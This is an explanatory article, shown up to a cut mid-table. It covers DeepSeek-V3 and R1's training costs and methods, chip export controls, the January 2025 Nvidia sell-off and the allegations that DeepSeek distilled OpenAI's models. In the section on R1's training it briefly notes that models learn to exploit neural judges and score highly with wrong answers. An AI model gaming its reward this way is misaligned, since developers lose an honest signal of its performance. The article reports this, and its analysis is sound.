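# DeepSeek-R1, compute efficiency and the export-control argument

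## What DeepSeek released and why chip stocks fell

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. Its controlling shareholder is Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming. Many people repeated the claim that R1 had cost under $6 million to train. One week after the release, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

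Many people also concluded from R1 that US export controls had failed. Since 2022, these rules had banned the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or required a license for it. Whether R1 showed that the controls had failed depends on several questions that commentators conflated that week. The first is how much each of the two models DeepSeek had released cost.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, the earlier model, on 26 December 2024, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). It is a general chat model roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a "mixture of experts", saves a great deal of compute, the calculation needed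 to train or run a model. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The same report put the cost of chip time at $5.576 million, a figure that later made headlines.

DeepSeek then built R1 by training V3's pretrained network further. The "under $6 million" figure quoted in late January was therefore for V3, and it was already a month old.

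Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run them. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). A company can sell below cost, but that is less of a worry with open weights because any firm could rent chips and offer R1 too, and the chip rent then sets the price.

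### How DeepSeek trained R1

The further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure. For each problem the model writes 16 answers. A program then checks them: it compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does the right format, with the reasoning set apart from the final answer. Each answer then gets a score relative to its own group:

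advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the group, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

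Using the group average also saves compute. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's version, group relative policy optimization, doesn't need this second network. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to judge answers, because models learn to exploit such judges and get high scores for wrong answers.

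DeepSeek first applied this procedure directly to V3's pretrained network, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. The network had already seen plenty of mathematics and code in pretraining. As the new training progressed, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It went back over its own steps more often, and its answers grew longer. But they were hard to read and switched between Chinese and English mid-argument.

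DeepSeek began training R1 on a few thousand readable worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then did supervised training on reasoning and general writing, and finished with reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety. The worked examples at first lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, but it later rose to 79.8%. Since R1-Zero had already reached 77.9%, most of the later work seems to have gone into making the model usable rather than better at mathematics.

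Guo and colleagues set R1's scores beside o1's:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The o1 scores come from OpenAI's reports because DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. The AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so a gap of 0.6 percentage points is less than a fifth of one problem. It is fair to call R1 level with o1 in mathematics, but it was somewhat behind on science questions and far behind on factual knowledge. Newer models have since overtaken both.

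### The chips DeepSeek used

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's best chip at the time, the H100, exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept nearly all of the H100's calculating speed for AI work but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, so it was legal to sell to China.

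A year later, in October 2023, the department dropped the link test and judged chips mainly by computing power, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but more and faster memory, so it is poor for training large models but rather good for running them. Nvidia could still legally sell it there in January 2025.

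DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on H800s, a chip that Nvidia could lawfully sell in China for most of 2023. The 2022 rule had led to slower communication between these chips, and DeepSeek put a lot of engineering into working around that. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a training schedule in which most of this communication happens while the chips are calculating, so they spend little time waiting for data.

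### The fall of 27 January 2025

On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% to $118.42. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) reports that the company lost $593 billion in market value, while *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports $589 billion. Either figure is more than double the previous record for a one-day loss by a Wall Street company, which Nvidia had set in September. The Philadelphia index of chip stocks fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020. The figures below come from Carew and colleagues, except those for GE Vernova, Meta and Apple, which come from *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025).

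| Company | Business | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation | Electricity, mostly nuclear | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Google, AI models | −4.2% |
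| Microsoft | Software, backer of OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Meta | Social media, open-weight models | +1.9% |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% |

Shares in several companies that sell electricity or equipment to data centres fell further than Nvidia's. The panic was confined to AI-related stocks; most US stocks rose and the Dow Jones index gained 0.7%, according to a newswire report in the Milwaukee Independent.

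An event study by Zhao (2025), *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, supports this pattern, though the working paper is still marked preliminary. Zhao measured abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January, meaning returns above or below what each share's usual relation to the market would predict. AI providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Among other US companies, those that had talked most about generative AI in earnings calls gained about 1.2% relative to those that had talked least, or some $200 billion across 733 firms. Investors apparently expected part of the AI sellers' losses to become gains for the companies that buy AI.

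Investors may have feared cheap AI or Chinese AI, and a later episode helps to separate the two explanations. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, another near-frontier model, at near-frontier prices. Taboga finds that the S&P 500 fell by almost the same amount both times (1.5%), but this time Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while two rival Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost 35% and 17%. The comparison points to cost as the worry in January 2025, but it is suggestive at best, because Taboga's returns are unadjusted and there was a lot of other news in the 2026 window, including a renewed US–Iran war.

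### Why it took a month

The timing of the fall fits poorly with the explanation that DeepSeek's reported costs caused it. The V3 report, which included the cost table, had been public since 26 December. It also disclosed that DeepSeek had used a model of the R1 series in V3's final training, so a careful reader could have known that a reasoning model was coming. R1 had been out for four full trading days before the fall, and on one of them, 22 January, AI stocks rallied on President Trump's announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres.

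Chip stocks fell on 27 January, and growing public attention to DeepSeek explains that date better than V3's cost does. Over the weekend of 25–26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US store. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, attributed this partly to the model's quality and partly to its visible reasoning, which users found interesting and which made them trust it. He added that the panic itself brought in more users. V3's cost plausibly mattered more once the same network had produced something like o1, but in that case stocks should have fallen on 21 January.

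A long essay arguing for a bet against Nvidia, partly because of DeepSeek, was spreading at the same time. Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published it on 24 January and saw 35 people reading it the next day. Investors with millions of followers then shared it, according to a MarketWatch story quoted in Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*. How much the essay moved prices is unknown.

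Nvidia's share price also reflected high expectations. Its shares had risen about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, and traded at 56 times earnings. At that valuation, doubts about growth several years out can sharply lower the share price in one session, even if nothing about the current quarter has changed.

### Does cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

The sellers reasoned that if a company can train and run a good model with a fraction of the compute, the world needs fewer chips, fewer data centres and less electricity. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, made roughly this argument to Carew and colleagues on the day of the sell-off, but qualified it with "if it's true".

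The counterargument is that people use more AI when it gets cheaper. Let *C* be the compute that a unit of AI work takes and *Q* the amount of work people want, so that chip demand is *D* = *Q* × *C*. The sellers assumed that *C* would fall and *Q* would stay roughly the same. But if each 1% fall in cost raises use by *e*%, then *D* varies as *C*¹⁻ᵉ, and greater efficiency reduces chip demand when *e* is below 1 and increases it when *e* is above 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency cuts demand to about a third if *e* is 0.5 and about triples it if *e* is 1.5. Economists call such an increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. *Betting Against Nvidia Again*, a post on the trading blog Slope of Hope, noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who brought it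 up that weekend.

Nobody knew *e* for AI in January 2025, so the paradox was only a possible rebuttal. Two other replies did not depend on the paradox. Brian Colello, an analyst at Morningstar, told Hansen and Alpert that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so buyers would take any capacity that efficiency freed up. He kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share, above its closing price. Nvidia praised R1 as an example of "test-time scaling", which means using more compute when answering to get better answers. A reasoning model may use little compute per token, but it writes far more tokens.

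Some of the reassurance was poorly reasoned. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, called the fall an over-reaction because, he said, DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs and not for data centres. But the phone app relies on a 671-billion-parameter model that runs in a data centre, on chips like Nvidia's.

### What happened afterwards

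Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) reported that Nvidia's market value had closed above $3 trillion again by Thursday 30 January. By early February, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had announced plans for more than $300 billion of combined capital spending in 2025, much of it on AI data centres. Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion that July and $5 trillion in October. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga's figures.

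Use grew even faster. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but the volume going to them still grew nearly fortyfold.

Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Chip demand did not fall, so the investors who sold on 27 January were wrong about the following eighteen months, but the numbers do not show that cheaper models caused the growth. Over the same period, models also became much more capable and took on long tasks that use many more tokens, and OpenRouter is only one marketplace, which was itself gaining customers. AI shares fell sharply again in the autumn of 2026, but after nearly two years of other news,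 that fall is not good evidence that the people who sold in January 2025 were right.

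## What the $5.6 million figure measures and whether it broke the trend

DeepSeek got its famous figure by counting the chip time that V3's training took, 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), and multiplying it by $2, an assumed hourly rent for an H800. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* splits the total by stage:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
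| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rental price is hypothetical, and at $3 per GPU-hour the same run would have cost $8.4 million. Right after giving the total, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. US agencies have since objected that the total also leaves out the cost of any data that DeepSeek distilled (took from the outputs of American models).

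Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives good reason to doubt some people's suspicion that DeepSeek lied about the chip time. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so V3's pretraining needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so the reported hours imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their top speed. That rate is unremarkable, and Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had cost so much. The check still relies partly on DeepSeek's word, because anyone can confirm the model's size from the released parameters but not the number of training tokens.

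### R1's own cost

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no training cost, and journalists used the figure for V3 instead. For example, TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* gives "the touted $5 million" as the cost of training R1.

DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. According to the paper, training R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, training R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, and creating the data for supervised training took 5,000 GPU-hours. (The paper gives the number of chips as 64*8, which some summaries misprint as 648.) The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. It again leaves out preparatory work, including experiments with a smaller model on older chips. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million in January, partly because it assumed 64 answers per problem, while DeepSeek used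 16.

The disclosure also weakens a suspicion raised in *DeepSeek Debates* by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. They thought DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute because the number would reveal more chips than the company had acknowledged. If the published numbers are right, R1 needed a quarter of V3's cluster for less than two weeks.

The final training runs for V3 and R1 together cost $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" is also true of R1 if one counts only those runs. The press's mix-up of the two models therefore caused little numerical error. The habit of comparing this number with everything American companies spend on AI was much more misleading.

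### What DeepSeek spent in total

A final training run is a small part of what a model costs. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, reports that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for Tülu 3. Its guess for V3 is that pretraining experiments took two to four times the compute of the reported run. Patel and colleagues tried to estimate all of DeepSeek's hardware, which it shares with the hedge fund High-Flyer.

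| What the figure counts | Amount | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| R1's training on top of V3 | $0.29 million | DeepSeek |
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Experiments for V3's pretraining | $11–22 million | Interconnects' multiple, at $2 an hour |
| One year of running DeepSeek | nearer $500 million than $5.5 million | Interconnects |
| Operating the servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues |
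| Buying the servers | about $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

The large figures are outside estimates, and reports of them differ. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gives the $1.6 billion figure as $1.3 billion.

None of this contradicts the $5.6 million figure. heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that the $1.6 billion covers servers for some 60,000 chips, or about $27,000 a chip. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $55 million to buy. DeepSeek used them on V3 for two months and still had them afterwards for other work. The $5.6 million is the rent for that single job, and DeepSeek had stated in print what the figure left out. TweakTown confused this rent with the price of the servers when it accused DeepSeek of misleading the market.

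Training a model is also only part of what American companies spend. Patel and colleagues note that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its leading model in 2024, but had to raise billions from investors because it also pays for experiments, data and staff. The fair comparison for V3's $5.6 million is therefore the tens of millions spent on training Sonnet.

### How V3 saved compute

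The largest saving came from the mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 257 small subnetworks called experts. One processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256, so V3 uses only 5.5% of its parameters on each token. Without correction, such routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts while the rest learn little. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly relied on adjusting the router's scores instead, lowering an expert's score when it has received too many tokens and raising it when it has received too few.

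Experts are stored on different chips, so data must move between chips. Epoch AI calculated that just sending each token to its experts over the slower network links would have taken 11 days of a 55-day run. With the return traffic and the backward pass, communication could easily have taken longer than the run. DeepSeek overlapped communication with calculation and also arranged for experts on nearby chips to be active together, so that more of the traffic used the faster links.

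V3 also does part of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Interconnects puts the gain at somewhat less than a doubling of effective compute, since only part of the model can use the shorter numbers. DeepSeek presented V3 as the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues say leading American laboratories had trained this way for some time. Both may be right, because those laboratories publish little and could have used the method without reporting it.

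V3's compressed attention memory drew much of the praise but does little to explain the $5.6 million. When a language model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token, so the store grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's method keeps one short vector per token and rebuilds the rest from it, which shrinks the store by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues. That makes the model cheaper to run, which matters a great deal for a reasoning model with long answers. But the method also adds arithmetic, so it isn't an obvious saving in training.

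Commentators often compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta released in 2024. Training Llama took 30.8 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on each token, about eleven times as many as the 37 billion V3 uses. V3's mixture-of-experts design therefore seems to account for nearly all of the difference in GPU-hours.

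The comparison makes V3 look better than it should because Llama 3.1 405B was inefficient for its time. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists Llama among models "widely believed" to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms. At $2 per GPU-hour, Llama's training run comes to about $62 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably cost less, beat Llama on four of the six tests that DeepSeek charted in the V3 report. V3 was much more efficient than Meta's best model, but Meta was not the leading developer.

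### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Within days of the sell-off, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was about as cheap as one should have expected. He writes that every leading company regularly finds innovations that reduce the compute needed for a given result. An innovation with a "compute multiplier" of 2 means that a result that used to take $10 million of compute takes $5 million. The multiplier is often about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. Amodei guesses that these innovations add up to a fourfold gain in compute efficiency each year.

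V3 came out later than the American models it was compared with, and in Amodei's view it was also somewhat worse. Both facts should make it cheaper:

expected saving = (yearly gain)^(years elapsed) × (quality shortfall)

V3 fell short of its American counterparts, so an American company could have matched it with less compute. Amodei puts this shortfall at a factor of 2, which he calls generous to DeepSeek. Efficiency was also expected to improve fourfold in the year that had passed, so a model like V3 should have cost an eighth as much as its American counterparts (4 × 2 = 8).

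Whether V3 broke the trend depends on what its American counterparts cost, and Amodei gives only "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the American model cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3. The table shows the saving the formula predicts after one year, with and without Amodei's shortfall.

| Yearly gain | Saving, twofold shortfall | Predicted cost | Saving, no shortfall | Predicted cost |
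|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6× | $5.0 million | 3× | $10.0 million |
| 4× | 8× | $3.8 million | 4× | $7.5 million |
| 6× | 12× | $2.5 million | 6× | $5.0 million |

Assuming a twofold shortfall, V3 cost more, at $5.6 million, than predicted at every rate of gain. Assuming no shortfall, it cost less than predicted at gains of 3 and 4, and slightly more at 6.

So the argument depends heavily on the shortfall, for which Amodei offers little evidence. In DeepSeek's chart, V3 beats GPT-4o on all six tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three, by a wide margin in mathematics. But DeepSeek chose the tests, and Amodei says Sonnet remained much better at real-world programming. A full year may also be too long a gap to assume, since he describes V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. With a seven-month gap, his other two numbers give an expected saving of only a factor of 4.5, which puts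 V3 slightly ahead of the trend.

Across all these choices, and still assuming a $30 million counterpart, V3 ranges from 2.2 times more expensive than the trend to 2.8 times cheaper. That is a good result for a company with fewer chips than its rivals, but far below the ratio people got by comparing $6 million with billions.

Amodei runs a competitor and was campaigning for tighter chip controls, so he is hardly a neutral judge. He also withheld the one cost needed to check his claim. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell a model, reached a similar view. Its best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency. Patel and colleagues also regard falling costs as normal, though they credit DeepSeek with reaching this combination of cost and ability first.

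The calculation concerns V3 only. Amodei found R1 much less interesting as engineering because it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, which several companies could achieve for a while. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later disclosed fits his argument well. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, wondered whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without worked examples. That is a reasonable complaint about his account of the science, but it doesn't affect the estimate of V3's cost.

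### How fast do methods improve?

Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain was a guess. Researchers have tried to measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, but their estimates vary widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put old and new models on one scale, because most tests become too easy within a few years. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, and estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test. They then assumed that capability *C* depends on training compute *F* like this:

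*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* rises as methods improve. Comparing larger and smaller models within the same generation of Meta's Llama, which share a training recipe, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

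The uncertainty is very large, and most of it comes from *k*. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of 5 and 4, the third implies a gain of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Following the models with the best methods, whether or not they were the most capable, raises the central estimate to about 9. Amodei's 4 is well within these ranges, but they also include values that would put V3 clearly ahead of or behind the trend.

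MIRI cites an earlier paper led by Ho, which found that efficiency improved about 3x a year in 2012–2023, and then estimates 16x to 60x a year for 2023–2025. The new estimate measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing model falls. V3 was catching up to existing models, so this is arguably the right measure for it, and at 16x a year it should have cost $1.9 million even if it had fully matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, according to the LessWrong comment about Llama, most of that speed comes from inefficient starting points, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. A wasteful model is easy to match with less compute, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably not so wasteful, so the lower rates seem the better guide here.

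A single yearly rate may also be the wrong measure, because some methods help more at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on work by Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over older LSTM networks that grows with compute. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this and assumed that scale makes no difference.

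Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this problem affects companies' own estimates. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and calculates that last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The company reports a threefold gain, but some of that gain exists only because it could afford a bigger run. For V3 the effect is probably modest, since a few tens of millions of dollars is within about a factor of ten of V3's own cost. Still, the effect suggests that DeepSeek's published methods may be worth more to companies with more chips.

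*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides newer evidence from Anthropic. It gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. V3's pretraining took about a thirtieth of that number, so a leading model trained on modest compute is normal by the standards of late 2026.

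Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. According to the Chinese report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's combined capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. DeepSeek got a similar jump between V3 and R1, which would not show up in a trend based on pretraining compute alone.

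### Did R1 change anyone's forecast?

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's models did not break the trend. He still expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and still thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He wrote that DeepSeek's models did not change this forecast because such forecasts had always assumed falling costs.

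The newsletter Interconnects came closer to recording a change of mind when it discussed V3, before R1 was released. It said that a year earlier, many would have thought the next generation of models would cost more than DeepSeek could afford. This is a revised view of who can compete, but it doesn't include dated forecasts from before and after, so readers can't tell how much anyone's view changed.

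Ho and colleagues' data suggest that forecasters did have reason to revise their predictions, but that the change came before R1. A straight line drawn through the leading models in September 2024 slightly underestimates the following year's capabilities, probably because of reasoning models, which began with o1. Their best-fitting break in the trend is earlier still, in spring 2024, when the yearly rise in capability roughly doubled. That date is tentative, because the method finds breaks an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that contain none.

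## The allegation that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

In the week of the sell-off, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If DeepSeek did this on a large scale, V3 and R1 were cheap partly because OpenAI had already paid for some of the work. Outsiders cannot check the accusation directly, because OpenAI has not released its usage logs and DeepSeek has not released its training data.

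### How distillation works

A developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems, and has the stronger model (the "teacher") answer them. The developer usually throws out answers that are wrong or unreadable, then trains the second model (the "student") to reproduce the rest one token at a time. For each answer, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log *p*(next token, given the prompt and the answer so far)

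Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. The loss would be zero if *p* were 1 for every token.

In the original distillation technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student model learns the teacher model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the one token chosen. Interconnects points out that the paid interfaces to American models don't reveal those probabilities, so a company that distills a rival's model has to work from the text alone.

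Another model's text answers can be enough to train on, and a developer pays for each answer only once. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

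DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, has one of the clearest demonstrations of how well training on another model's outputs works. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller open-weight models on them, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it trained one of the same base models, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The scores below come from the paper.

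| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, distilled from R1 | 72.6% |

A small model with a good teacher can therefore get most of the way to R1's 79.8% on the AIME without doing any reinforcement learning itself. That makes it understandable that people suspected R1 had a teacher too, but it doesn't show that R1 needed one, because reinforcement learning works much better on large models. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gain on the AIME, while the same approach worked very well on the far larger R1-Zero.

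### What the accusers made public in 2025

The most concrete allegation appears in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), which cites unnamed people. They said Microsoft's security researchers had noticed a large flow of data out of OpenAI's developer interface in the autumn of 2024 and believed the people responsible might be linked to DeepSeek. New Straits Times' *Microsoft probing if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data* (2025) reports that Microsoft alerted OpenAI and declined to comment on the story. The timing fits, since DeepSeek finished V3 that December. But a possible link is weak evidence, and a large download doesn't show whether anyone used the data to train a model.

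OpenAI made the accusation to the *Financial Times* but would not give the newspaper any evidence, according to Gizmodo. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) reported that he did not say what the evidence was.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation. It relied on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning from its models. The statement was more specific than anything OpenAI had said in January, but it came from the same accuser and again did not include the underlying logs. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing the practice. According to ASIS International, executives of OpenAI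 and Anthropic have also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they detected distillation from China.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. Its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. According to the R1 paper, DeepSeek created R1's reasoning examples by having R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems, keeping the readable attempts with correct answers, and using human annotators and V3 to rewrite them in a more natural style.

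Two other facts support the denial. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so the text most useful for training another model was not normally available. R1-Zero had also learned to reason without worked examples.

Neither fact rules out that V3, R1's base model, had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This could matter for R1, because reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that the network already sometimes produces. A network trained on a lot of machine-written reasoning may produce good reasoning more often.

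DeepSeek tested whether a model could improve at reasoning without exposure to o1's outputs by using Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So a model can improve at reasoning this way without having seen anything from o1. The test is less informative about V3, which is almost a hundred times larger and ended up with a far higher score, and it does not rule out an effect from text generated by OpenAI's older models.

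It is also unclear whether V3's supervised training data included OpenAI outputs. R1 reused part of that data in its roughly 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other non-reasoning tasks, and DeepSeek's denial to the referees covered only reasoning examples. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says an older DeepSeek model generated the non-reasoning answers and humans checked them, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. However, R1-Zero skipped the supervised stage, so distilled data from that stage could not explain its mathematical ability.

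Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the recipe works well enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications seem the strongest evidence because they don't depend on DeepSeek's word. They make it unlikely that R1's reasoning depended on copying o1, but they don't rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs in some way.

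### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The shares below are calculated from Anthropic's counts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share | Main targets |
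|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 78.5% | Programming, use of software tools |
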